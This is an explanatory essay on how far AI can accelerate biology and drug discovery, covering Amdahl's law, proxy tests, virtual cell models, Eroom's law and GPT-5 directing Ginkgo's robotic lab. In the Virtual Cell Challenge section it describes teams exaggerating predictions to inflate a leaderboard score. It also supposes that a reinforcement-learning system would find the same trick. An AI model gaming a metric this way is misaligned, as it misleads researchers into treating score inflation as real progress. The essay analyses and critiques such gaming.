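This works only if the real cause is among the eight. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project was failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket in one of the cell-culture wells and interfering with a reaction. A hundred more wells with the same gasket would have failed the same way.

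Parallel testing also cannot replace learning from one experiment before choosing the next, because there are usually far too many possibilities to try them all. RNA has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to fill just ten positions. That is already more than all of Lila's tests, and a typical mRNA is hundreds or thousands of letters long. Lila therefore feeds its results back into the model so that the next designs start from what worked, but it has to wait for the laboratory again each time.

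### Amdahl's law

Engineers have a formula for what happens when only part of a job gets faster. It is called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Let the whole job take one unit of time. A share p of it becomes s times faster, so that part now takes p/s. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The new total is:

(1 − p) + p/s

The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

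S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), so the whole job can't speed up by more than that factor, however fast the improved part becomes.

Ran Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies Amdahl's law to biomedical research. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses takes 5% of a project, and AI makes this work 100 times faster, the project takes 0.95 + 0.0005 = 0.9505 of its original time, a saving of just under 5%. A five-year project would finish about three months early. If that work took half of the project, the same AI would make the project 1.98 times faster. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would be only twice as fast.

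Blekhman's 5% is an illustrative figure, but he gives specific examples of what fills the rest of the time. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some disease models give a first useful result only once the animals have aged. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. Ethics boards, biosafety offices and university lawyers must all give their approval, and journals later struggle to find reviewers. He thinks AI currently improves almost none of this.

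He may be underrating what AI can do about paperwork. NDTV reports that at the drug company Enveda, Claude drafted in four hours a regulatory document that normally takes about three months. If all other work was waiting on that document, Claude removed the kind of institutional delay he lists. But three months is only 2.5% of a ten-year drug programme, so his arithmetic still holds, and Claude would have to remove many such delays before patients noticed a difference.

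### Fewer experiments

The main reply to Blekhman is that a better researcher does more than think faster between the same experiments. A better researcher also needs fewer of them. Leaving grants and approvals aside for the moment, the time a project takes is roughly:

T = t + n × d

Here t is the total thinking time, n is the number of experiments that have to run one after another, and d is the length of each experiment. Blekhman applies Amdahl's law by shrinking t while keeping n and d fixed.

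A project with 10 months of thinking and ten successive 5-month experiments lasts 60 months. Making the thinking 100 times faster cuts this to 50.1 months, a speed-up of 1.2x. If the thinking still takes 10 months but better choices reduce the number of experiments from ten to two, the project takes 10 + (2 × 5) = 20 months, a speed-up of 3x. With both improvements, it takes 10.1 months, a speed-up of 5.9x. This is consistent with Amdahl's law because the experiments are no longer in the part of the job that stays the same.

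The failed cell culture shows how better choices could do this. If the laboratory can run only one test at a time, checking the eight possible causes one by one may take seven rounds, but it needs only three if it can design each test to rule out half of the remaining causes. Amodei makes the same point in a footnote, suggesting that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments so that the second can concentrate on the key questions. He gives no figure for the reduction, and the fivefold cut above is only an illustration.

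He does offer some evidence that insight is scarcer than laboratory time. A small number of researchers make a large share of the big discoveries, and often make more than one, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that biologists now use to edit genes. He says people had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could be used this way.

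Better thinking could not have removed all of the 25-year delay in developing CRISPR. Biologists noticed the odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but nobody showed by experiment that they were part of an immune system until 2007. In 2012, researchers showed they could programme that system to cut chosen DNA. A cleverer biologist might have guessed the function sooner, but somebody still had to do the experiments.

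A reader who commented on Blekhman's essay proposed a way to measure whether AI makes better choices. When an AI ranks candidate drugs, the laboratory would test two or three lower-ranked ones alongside the top-ranked ones and compare how often each group works. Over many screens, the difference would show how much the ranking helped. A similar comparison, with and without the model, could show how many rounds of experiments a model saves when it directs a laboratory's work, as GPT-5 did at Ginkgo Bioworks.

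Some delays would remain even if the model chose experiments perfectly. If the 60-month project also had to wait 15 months for a grant, the fivefold cut in experiments would shorten it from 75 months to 35, a speedup of 2.1x instead of 3x. There are also few experiments to cut where n is already small. Even a drug that works on the first attempt usually has to pass each trial phase once, so most of the savings would have to come from the many rounds of design and testing before any patient takes it.

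### A laboratory that claims a one-day cycle

The remaining quantity in the formula, d, is the length of each experiment. Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, says it can go from an AI-designed drug to data from mice in 24 hours. That would be 14 to 28 times faster than Malina's two to four weeks.

One of the company's recruiting advertisements, jobless.dev's *Founding Scientist (In-Vivo)*, describes the intended daily cycle. A model proposes a molecule overnight, chemists make it by lunchtime, and a scientist injects it that afternoon in a study of about 150 mice. The first results arrive two hours later, and the chemists and machine-learning team then choose the next batch. The company says that in six months it designed more than 270 candidates, made 126 custom compounds and ran more than 138 placebo-controlled mouse trials. That averages about one trial every 1.3 days, which is consistent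 with a very fast laboratory, but trials can overlap and no outside group has published a check of the figures.

Most of the speed came from reorganising the physical work. Blekhman points out that only one of the platform's six parts, drug design, is AI-related. The company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. The advertisement lists core hours of 12 a day, six days a week, and the company was also recruiting a peptide chemist for the night shift.

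It also helped that Capable chose a condition that shows results quickly. Its first programme aims to let adults get by on less sleep, and a laboratory needs only one night to record how long a mouse sleeps. Capable says it is also interested in Alzheimer's disease, which develops over decades in people.

Blekhman concludes that the speed-up did not come from the AI. That is a fair description of what Capable changed, but a faster laboratory makes a fast designer more valuable. Suppose a person needs a week to design a molecule and the laboratory needs three weeks to test it. Even an AI that designed instantly would only cut the cycle from four weeks to three, making it 1.33 times faster. If the laboratory needed only one day, the same AI would cut the cycle from eight days to one, making it 8 times faster. Capable would benefit much less from its laboratory if each new design took a week.

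The one-day cycle applies only through the mouse tests. Capable has said it plans a first safety study in people in 2026, and that study will take as long as side effects take to appear in the volunteers.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei predicts that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he summarises as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still thought powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further, so slow progress in medicine today does not count against the forecast.

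Amodei and Blekhman disagree about p, the share of research time that more intelligence can reduce. The maximum speedup is 1/(1 − p), so a project can go ten times faster only if p is at least 90%. Blekhman's illustrative 5% limits the speedup to about 1.05x. Much of the disagreement comes from what each expects AI to do. Blekhman is thinking of current tools that read papers, propose hypotheses and analyse data. Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that also designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them and invents better methods of measurement, so p covers nearly all of the work. Like Blekhman, he expects some of the work to stay slow. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because experiments take a certain amount of time and some things take several attempts to learn.

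Amodei is also counting discoveries across all of biology, and that count can rise without any single project finishing sooner. Ten times as many independent projects would produce about ten times as many discoveries, even if each took as long as it does now. He thinks many, perhaps most, important discoveries are independent in this way. But ten times as many projects would need many more laboratories, animals and patients, which a model can't supply through intelligence alone.

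Amodei's forecast also depends on much faster trials. He allows about a year for the whole process if a drug works very well, pointing to the COVID-19 vaccines that regulators approved in nine months, and he assumes that a few tries will be enough. At today's pace, with one to four years for Phase III alone, 5 to 10 years would leave room for only one or two generations of drugs, each building on results from the last. He admits that some successes might not be visible in time, since no study could yet have shown a doubling of the human lifespan achieved within the decade.

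In his essay responding to Amodei's, McCarty mostly shares Amodei's hopes but thinks many of the present bottlenecks are physical. Biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it, and a model can't learn the answer from data that nobody has collected. Anthropic seems to accept at least part of this. It has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, says real laboratory work is still the final test and will be for a while.

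In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question how much progress each piece of research brings. The number of papers published per year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they cite, stayed level or slowed. They suspect that the growth in papers is partly to blame, because scientists can't read them all and stick to work that is already famous, so new ideas get lost. On this view, using AI to produce research faster is like adding lanes to a road when the hold-up is at a toll booth. If AI tripled the output of research but the average piece contributed a third as much, science would progress no faster than before.

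Narayanan and Kapoor admit that measures of progress are crude. One measure, which looks at whether later papers cite a work without citing its predecessors, does not count AlphaFold as a breakthrough. A reader also objected that the essay is about AI like the language models of July 2025, whereas people who make forecasts like Amodei's mean far more capable AI. That is a fair objection to using the essay to rebut those forecasts, although scientists would still have no more hours in the day to read what a much better AI published.

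The problem seems to extend to medicine, even though a drug can help a patient whether or not anyone reads the paper about it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured medical progress by life expectancy and found that each researcher was contributing less over time. A count of AI-designed molecules, or of mice dosed per day, could therefore rise tenfold without settling the argument. A tenfold rise in treatments that make patients live longer would be strong evidence for Amodei, but it would take years to appear because trials are slow.

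## Why can simulations, cells and animals not replace the real test?

Trials in patients take years, so drug developers make most of their choices using faster tests, such as running a simulation or giving the compound to cells in a dish or to mice. The result of each test is a proxy, a quantity that people measure because the one that matters is too slow, costly or vague to measure. An AI could collect millions of proxy scores in the time one trial takes. How much it learns from them depends on the proxy's predictive validity, which is how closely its ranking of candidates matches their ranking on the outcome that matters.

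### What a physical test adds

A simulation computes the consequences of the laws and data its makers put into it. The consequences may surprise them, but they can't include the effects of a fact nobody has recorded or a law nobody has found. A physical test can show those effects, because the materials follow the laws of nature whether or not anyone knows them.

In 1982 Dan Shechtman passed a beam of electrons through a metal alloy and saw a pattern with five-fold symmetry. Crystallographers believed this was impossible, because atoms in a regularly repeating crystal can't be arranged that way. Many scientists were hostile to the finding for years. But atoms can be ordered without repeating, in structures now called quasicrystals, and Shechtman won a Nobel Prize 29 years after his observation. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific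 Discovery*, think a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern because it contradicted the training data. A simulation that allowed only repeating crystals could not have produced the pattern.

Most missing facts are more ordinary. Scientists rarely publish failed experiments or the small adjustments that make a recipe work. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 project in which researchers trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make a family of crystals. The model then chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did, but somebody had to run the failed reactions first. Similarly, nobody simulating the cells would have thought to include the leaking gasket in Sam Rodriques's laboratory.

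Even when scientists know the physical laws, they may not be able to do the calculation. Quantum mechanics governs every atom in a cell, but nobody can solve its equations for anything that large. For materials, researchers use an approximation called density functional theory. Bisht and colleagues say one such calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for whether a material is stable, while trying to make the material can take months.

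Calculation works better on narrower questions. Ryu, in *Toward Accelerating the Entire Design–Make–Test Cycle with AI*, describes free energy perturbation, which simulates gradually changing one molecule into a similar one to predict which binds more tightly to a protein. Its typical error is about 1 kilocalorie per mole, or roughly a factor of five in binding strength. That is accurate enough to replace some laboratory measurements on closely related compounds, but the method doesn't predict whether the liver will break down the drug.

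### Proteins, where computation was enough

If the equations are too hard to solve, a model can sometimes learn the answer from past measurements. Protein structure is the best example. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their sequence largely determines the shape it folds into. Finding that shape by experiment could take months or years. AlphaFold now predicts many structures in minutes.

Protein structure prediction had an unusually good measure of success. In a contest called CASP, which began in 1994, organisers collect structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so teams cannot look up the answers. The teams receive only the sequences and submit predictions, and the organisers check how close each part of the predicted chain is to its measured position. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and a high score usually means that the team has found the right shape.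 Researchers informally treat about 90 as comparable to an experiment. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92.

It also had the data that experimenters had spent decades collecting. Their public archive, the Protein Data Bank, now holds more than 220,000 structures, according to Ryu. The entries all give atomic positions in much the same format, so developers could train and test each new model without running a new experiment.

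Even with AlphaFold, scientists still need experiments to learn what a protein does. Antibodies are proteins, and designing a good one still requires measuring how tightly it binds. Aureka (2026) describes a blind contest in which 29 organisations submitted antibodies against part of the coronavirus spike protein, one of the most thoroughly studied proteins in the world. The organisers had to make and test 511 antibodies to find out which were best. Aureka, which won one of the three tasks, says its best design bound about 2,000 times more tightly than the antibody it started from.

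### Cells, where it has not been

Many biologists want a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. The training data often come from Perturb-seq, an experiment in which researchers turn chosen genes up or down in many cells, then count the RNA molecules in each cell to see which other genes became more or less active. Many drugs block a single protein, so turning down the gene for that protein roughly shows what such a drug would do.

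Counting a cell's RNA destroys the cell. *PerturbDiff* (2026) explains that researchers therefore can't check a prediction against the same cell before and after a change, and have to compare whole populations. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as a close match to a population of slightly different cells, whereas a predicted protein structure can be compared with a measured one.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models, including five foundation models that had first learned general patterns from the RNA of very large numbers of cells. The main test used data from a line of leukaemia cells in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the data for all the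 single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half.

The comparison was a rule that anyone could apply with a pocket calculator. It adds the two separate effects:

predicted activity = yₐ + y_b − y₀

Here yₐ and y_b are the measured activities of a third gene after turning up gene A or gene B alone, and y₀ is its activity in undisturbed cells, all on a logarithmic scale. If turning up A raises the third gene's activity by 1 unit and turning up B raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts that turning up both will raise it by 1.5. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule.

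The rule can't predict surprises, where the effect of two genes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Predicting these surprises is a good reason to want a model. The researchers found 5,035 of them among 124,000 possibilities, about 4%. None of the models identified them better than a rule that always predicted an undisturbed cell.

The models also did poorly on genes that nobody had disturbed in their training data. None consistently beat predicting the average response to all the other genes. A simple linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in a different type of cell did better. Pretraining on huge collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly. So the useful data came from experiments in which somebody had changed a gene and measured the result.

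Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, although they asked the models' developers to check their code. Others have reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, by Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) at Pfizer, reports a simple baseline that beat the leading deep-learning models. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as three established methods across ten datasets. But *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that newer comparisons have found measures on which foundation models do better, and it describes the question as open.

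### A contest over the score

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, set out to give virtual cells their own version of CASP. For its 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge it turned down 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the three scores:

- The differential expression score measured whether a model named the right genes as more or less active.
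- The perturbation discrimination score measured whether the prediction for one gene was closer to the true result for that gene than to the results for the others.
- The mean absolute error measured how far the prediction was from the measured activity, averaged over all genes.

Almost every model did worse on the third score than a baseline that predicted the average cell. The rules didn't penalise teams for this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores.

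Teams then found that they could raise the discrimination score by exaggerating their predictions. Let p be the predicted change in each gene's activity and t the true change for one of the candidate perturbations. The score used the distance Σ|p − t|, added up over all the genes. Cautious predictions, with p close to zero, tend to end up nearest to whichever perturbation had the weakest effect. If a team multiplies its predictions by a large number s, the distance becomes:

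s × Σ|p| − Σ sign(p) × t

The first term is the same for every perturbation the prediction is compared with, so the ranking now depends only on whether the predicted directions (up or down) match the true ones. The model's score goes up even though it has learned nothing new about the cell.

*Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that simple transformations of the data multiplied some scores several times over, and that transformed random data sometimes beat the top models. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that a method from 1970 led the leaderboard for a while and finished 15th. Arc Institute says the effect of scaling on scores was not a bug, and that teams still needed real biological signal to do well on the differential expression score. The winning entry did use knowledge of biology, but a reinforcement-learning system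 trained on that leaderboard would very likely have found the scaling trick, and its higher scores would have looked like progress.

Arc responded by adding a prize for the team with the best average rank across seven scores. There is still no standard choice of scores, and *VCBench* (2026), a set of tests for the same kind of model, lists 26.

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) set a harder task. It asked teams to predict the effects of disturbing types of cell for which the models had no such data in training, and ranked the teams on six measures. Arc chose this task because researchers can't easily experiment on many of the cells they care about, such as rare cells or diseased cells that won't grow properly in a dish. This also makes the predictions researchers most need the hardest to check.

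Illumina, a maker of DNA-sequencing machines, won Arc's virtual cell competition with a score of 0.440; the runner-up scored 0.335. All five leading teams started from real experiments in other cells and adjusted the results to suit the new cells, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). They could do this because 277 of the 300 test genes already appeared in public data from one widely used cell line. The third-placed team had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells but still combined the model's output with earlier experiments.

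The models still missed much of what made each type of cell different. In a practice round, the ten leading models predicted responses that were too alike across cell types, with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 in the experiments. They also predicted too many changes. In the experiments, turning down one gene typically changed 22 to 44 others significantly, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said the models did not yet add much to a direct measurement from another cell line.

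More data may help. Illumina credits its win partly to a collection of experiments covering more than 200 cell lines. In a January 2026 announcement from Tahoe Therapeutics, Arc's executive director, Silvana Konermann, said that good data of this kind were still scarce. Google DeepMind says its later model, *CellGemma*, captures nearly 50% more biological signal than a simple average. Google's academic partners have used it to pick drugs that made resistant tumour cells vulnerable to an immunotherapy, and confirmed the effect in the laboratory.

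### The arithmetic of choosing by proxy

A perfect virtual cell would reproduce one laboratory measurement, but a gap would remain between that measurement and a patient's health. In Sequoia Capital's *Arc Institute’s Patrick Hsu on Building an App Store for Biology*, Arc co-founder Patrick Hsu calls testing in animals and then people the real bottleneck.

Developers can partly make up for a weak proxy by testing more candidates, and it is possible to work out how much this helps. Let X be a candidate's score on the proxy and R its true value to patients. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Then:

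R = rX + √(1 − r²) × ε

Here ε is random variation that has nothing to do with X. Now test N candidates and choose the one with the highest X. Choosing this way does nothing to ε, which averages zero, so the expected true value of the chosen candidate is:

E[R] = r × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected highest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 2.51 for 100 draws, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million.

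A laboratory that tests 10,000 candidates with a proxy that correlates with the real outcome at r = 0.3 can expect the candidate it picks to be 0.3 × 3.85 = 1.16 standard deviations better than average. A laboratory that tests 100 candidates with a proxy at r = 0.5 can expect 0.5 × 2.51 = 1.25. To match that, the first laboratory would have to test about 40,000 candidates, 400 times as many as the second.

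| Correlation with true value | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 3.47 | 4.38 |

AI makes it easy to screen more candidates, which means moving to the right in this table. Going from 100 candidates to a million gains only a quarter of a standard deviation with a proxy of r = 0.1, but more than two with r = 0.9. Faster search is therefore most useful to people who already have a good proxy.

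*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) studied a closely related model, in which developers pass every candidate above some threshold and then find out how many really work. Over much of the range examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley think many people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 small or undetectable.

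Adding more tests is a poor substitute for a good one. In one example, where the best tenth of candidates are considered good, a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with results in patients must screen 14 candidates for each good one identified. Three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 must screen 70. A second test can even make the choice worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with results in patients. This could easily happen with an AI model trained to predict the results of a cell test, because it would reproduce the test's errors and then appear to confirm them.

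Real data may not follow a normal distribution, but Scannell and Bosley often got similar results with other distributions. A bigger concern for AI is that the formula assumes the correlation holds even for extreme scores. A system that pushes the score up may arrive at candidates unlike any used to check the proxy, as the teams that exaggerated their predictions did. In that case, the table may be too optimistic.

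### Eroom's law

Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain a long decline in the productivity of drug research. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, falling nearly 100-fold in total. This trend is called Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, after the law describing the steady improvement of computer chips.

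Over part of the same period, the tools improved greatly. Scannell and Bosley cite estimates that a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many compounds per year by the end of the 1990s, that screening them against a protein became ten times cheaper, and that DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster. If the number of candidates were the main limit, discovering drugs should have become much cheaper.

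A common explanation is that chemists found the easy drugs first, but Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this seldom explain what made those drugs easy. They suggest that if a laboratory model of a disease predicts well what will happen in patients, researchers soon use it to find good drugs. The disease then becomes less attractive to work on, and the model falls out of use, which leaves the diseases whose models predict badly. On this account, the average model in use got worse over the decades, and even a small fall in its validity could cancel a huge gain in speed.

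This is a hypothesis, because nobody has a record of how the average correlation changed between 1950 and 2010. Stricter regulation and competition from good existing drugs probably raised costs too, and the decline levelled off after 2010. Still, the industry has already had several large increases in the number of molecules it could test without a matching increase in medicines, so cheap AI-designed molecules may not bring one either.

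### Better proxies

Some poor predictions come from unreliable experiments. *Managing risks in drug discovery* cites a review of 53 landmark cancer studies in which researchers could reproduce the main findings of only six. Larger samples and more careful methods can fix this, but when mice respond differently from people, repeating the experiment only measures the mouse response more precisely.

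Animals predict some things well, and regulators rely on them to catch dangerous compounds before people take them. They are less reliable at predicting whether a treatment works. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* reports that about a third of highly cited animal findings carried over to randomised trials in people, and that in stroke there is no evidence that they carried over at all. Some of the treatments in the other two thirds had never been tested in such a trial, so not all of them had failed.

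Human genetics often does better, because inherited differences in a gene can show what changing it does in people. People born with a broken copy of the PCSK9 gene have unusually low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks, which suggested that a drug blocking the PCSK9 protein would be useful and reasonably safe. Regulators approved the first such drugs in 2015, and large trials later confirmed that they prevent heart attacks. Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2024 that, across the industry, a drug was 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market if genetic evidence linked its target to the disease.

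An AI can search existing genetic records in seconds, which gives it fast feedback about people. But these records provide better evidence about the target than about the drug. A molecule aimed at the right protein can still damage the liver, and the effect of a gene that protects people from birth may not predict what happens when a sick person starts treatment at 60. Many diseases also have no known variant as informative as the broken PCSK9 gene.

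In 2026 some people working on AI for drug discovery argued that more effort should go into the tests. Ryu calculates that doubling the speed of laboratory work would cut a typical 35-day cycle of designing, making and testing compounds to 19.5 days, saving far more time than faster design could. Bisht and colleagues want scientific simulations to serve as automatic checks during training. Inductive Bio (2026), a company that predicts how the body handles drugs, is leading a US government project worth up to $21 million to model liver and heart damage. If such models work, chemists could reject a harmful molecule before making it. Under the selection formula, this kind of investment makes sense, provided that the new tests are more valid as well as faster.

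It is hard to find out how well a proxy predicts patients' results, because measuring the correlation requires patient results for many drugs. With n drugs, the standard error of an estimated correlation is roughly (1 − r²)/√n. If the true correlation is 0.3, results from 20 drugs would leave a standard error of about 0.2, which is too large to tell a useful proxy from a useless one. Reducing the error to 0.05, enough to know the correlation to within about 0.1 either way, would take around 330 drugs. Few diseases have had that many drugs tested in patients. The drugs that reached trials were also mostly those that already looked good on older proxies, which makes the comparison harder. A company can build a new proxy in months and then wait many years to learn how reliable it is.

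## What happens when an AI runs its own laboratory experiments?

In a closed-loop laboratory, an AI designs experiments, machines run them, and the results go back to the AI for the next round. This setup suits problems like finding out how much protein a mixture of chemicals produces. A laboratory can measure that in about a day without involving patients, and that amount is itself what the researcher wants to know.

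In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues. The paper describes how GPT-5, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, designed experiments for Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. The authors all work or used to work for the two companies, which paid for the study.

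### Six rounds in six months

Biologists usually make a protein by growing living cells that produce it. In cell-free protein synthesis, they break the cells open and use the extract instead, adding DNA that encodes the protein, along with amino acids, salts and a source of energy. The ingredients affect one another, so the best amount of each is hard to guess. GPT-5 searched for mixtures that made protein at the lowest cost per gram. The test protein glows green, so a machine could calculate the yield from the brightness.

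The robots used plastic plates with 384 tiny wells each. For each plate, GPT-5 designed 78 different mixtures, each tested in four wells, and the remaining wells held controls and known amounts of the protein. Software rejected any design the robots could not carry out. The robots then dispensed the ingredients, usually kept the plate at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 received the yields, wrote notes interpreting them, and designed the next batch.

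| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Adjusted the stock solutions because repeat measurements disagreed |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Afterwards, began buying ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Made some of the new ingredients available |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Brought in a new DNA template and a better cell extract; gave GPT-5 a computer, web access, more data and the leading paper |
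| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change reported |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Selected designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning against an expert checklist |

The published totals don't agree. Smith and colleagues count 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures for the six rounds, but later say that they ran over 580 plates and tested 36,000 mixtures in all. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) applies the larger figures to the six rounds, and Ginkgo Bioworks advertised "over 36,000 experiments". The smaller count is better for the six rounds, because the plates in the table add up to 480. The other hundred or so were presumably follow-up tests. However, the mixtures in the table add up to only 28,008, not 29,527.

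The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, which a group at Northwestern University released in August 2025. The new mixture also yielded 27% more protein, 3.04 grams per litre compared with 2.39.

### Where the time went

Six 20-hour incubations take five days, less than 3% of six months. Smith and colleagues don't break down the rest of the time, but they describe several things that must have used it up.

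In the first round, wells containing the same mixture often gave very different yields, with a typical spread of more than 40% of the average. GPT-5's notes described the problem, and Ginkgo's staff fixed it by diluting some stock solutions so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately, and changing others so that solids stopped forming in them. They tested the new solutions by hand. The typical spread fell to 17%.

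This repair cut the spread from 40% to 17%. If the errors in the four wells are independent, that reduced the uncertainty in their average from about 20% to about 8.5%. Without the repair, the laboratory would have needed about five and a half times as many wells for every mixture to get the same precision (40² / 17²).

Supplies probably caused the later delays. Staff had to order the ingredients GPT-5 specified, prepare new batches of cell extract and have an outside company produce the DNA in bulk. Ginkgo's laboratory was also doing other work, and at busy times plates sat in the incubator for up to 30 hours.

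The last three rounds took two months, so the first three must have taken about four. The two halves used almost the same number of plates, 242 and 238, so the laboratory went from about 60 plates a month to about 119. The machines could presumably have run at the faster pace from the start. Much of the early delay therefore seems to have come from getting a new process to work, and a second, similar project might avoid some of it.

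Even at the faster pace, a round took about 20 days, and incubation accounted for 4% of that time. Neither a faster model nor faster chemistry would have shortened the round much. Reorganising the physical work, as Capable did for its mouse tests, might save more.

### Small wells and larger tubes

GPT-5 learned mainly from the small wells, but the record of $422 comes from 2-millilitre tubes, which staff filled by hand. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in a tube and 0.29 in a small well. The tubes probably yielded more because the reaction needs oxygen, which enters through the liquid's surface, and the tubes had about five times as much surface per unit of volume as the small wells.

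A proxy that reads ten times too low can still be useful if it puts the mixtures in the right order. The preprint lists six leading mixtures:

| Cost per gram in tubes | Yield in tubes (g/L) | Yield in small wells (g/L) |
|---|---|---|
| $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| $425 | 3.01 | 0.33 |
| $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |
| $446 | 2.92 | 0.49 |
| $466 | 2.77 | 0.78 |
| $470 | 2.75 | 0.53 |

Among the six hand-picked winners, the two that were cheapest in tubes had the lowest yields in the small wells, and the one with the highest yield in the wells was fifth cheapest in tubes. Six hand-picked mixtures can't show how well the wells ranked thousands, and some of the well measurements were very noisy (one measurement of 0.78 had a standard deviation of 0.58). The wells were probably good for identifying mixtures that barely worked. But they were poor for choosing among the best ones, and the team had to retest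 a varied selection in larger vessels to find the winner.

The best mixture also depends on the size of the reactions a laboratory runs. Multiplying cost per gram by yield gives about $1,283 per litre for the cheapest mixture, so in small wells its protein would cost around $4,400 per gram. Protein from the mixture in the fifth row would cost about $1,650 per gram in small wells, and protein from the one in the third row about $1,800, but the measurements are too noisy to show which of the two is cheaper. A laboratory that runs its own reactions in small wells should choose one of them.

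The green protein stands in for the proteins people want to make. Smith and colleagues tried one of the leading mixtures on twelve other proteins. Six showed up on a standard gel and nine on a more sensitive test. OpenAI acknowledges that it has not yet shown that the savings carry over to other proteins or other cell-free systems.

### What made the protein cheaper?

The biggest jump in performance came in round four, when people replaced the DNA template, improved the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 its new tools and the Northwestern paper, all at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that this makes it hard to tell what caused the gain. OpenAI's announcement says that GPT-5 set the record within three rounds of getting the tools and the paper, but doesn't mention that the DNA and extract improved at the same time.

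The costs suggest that the recipe itself contributed only a small part of the saving. Northwestern's mixture costs $1,676 per litre, including about $144 for chemical ingredients, with the rest going to extract and DNA. The new mixture costs about $393 less per litre. Its chemicals cost roughly $79, which accounts for only about $65 of that saving. The other $328 comes from using less extract and DNA. Ginkgo's standard protocol put the same amount of both in every well, so people seem to have chosen those amounts before GPT-5 designed anything.

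GPT-5 still had to find chemicals that worked well with less extract, and the rise in yield accounts for nearly half of the fall in cost per gram. It is unclear how much of that rise is due to GPT-5, because Smith and colleagues compared their yield with Northwestern's published figure, and extracts differ between laboratories. Testing both recipes side by side with the same extract and DNA would have shown what the new recipe added.

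Some evidence favours the model. Before it had access to the web or the Northwestern group's paper, GPT-5 proposed several ingredients that the group had independently found important, including ribose and cheaper precursors of RNA's building blocks. The paper came out six days before GPT-5's release, so it is unlikely to have been in the model's training data. Costs had also fallen in rounds two and three, and kept falling in rounds five and six, when the new DNA and extract were already in use.

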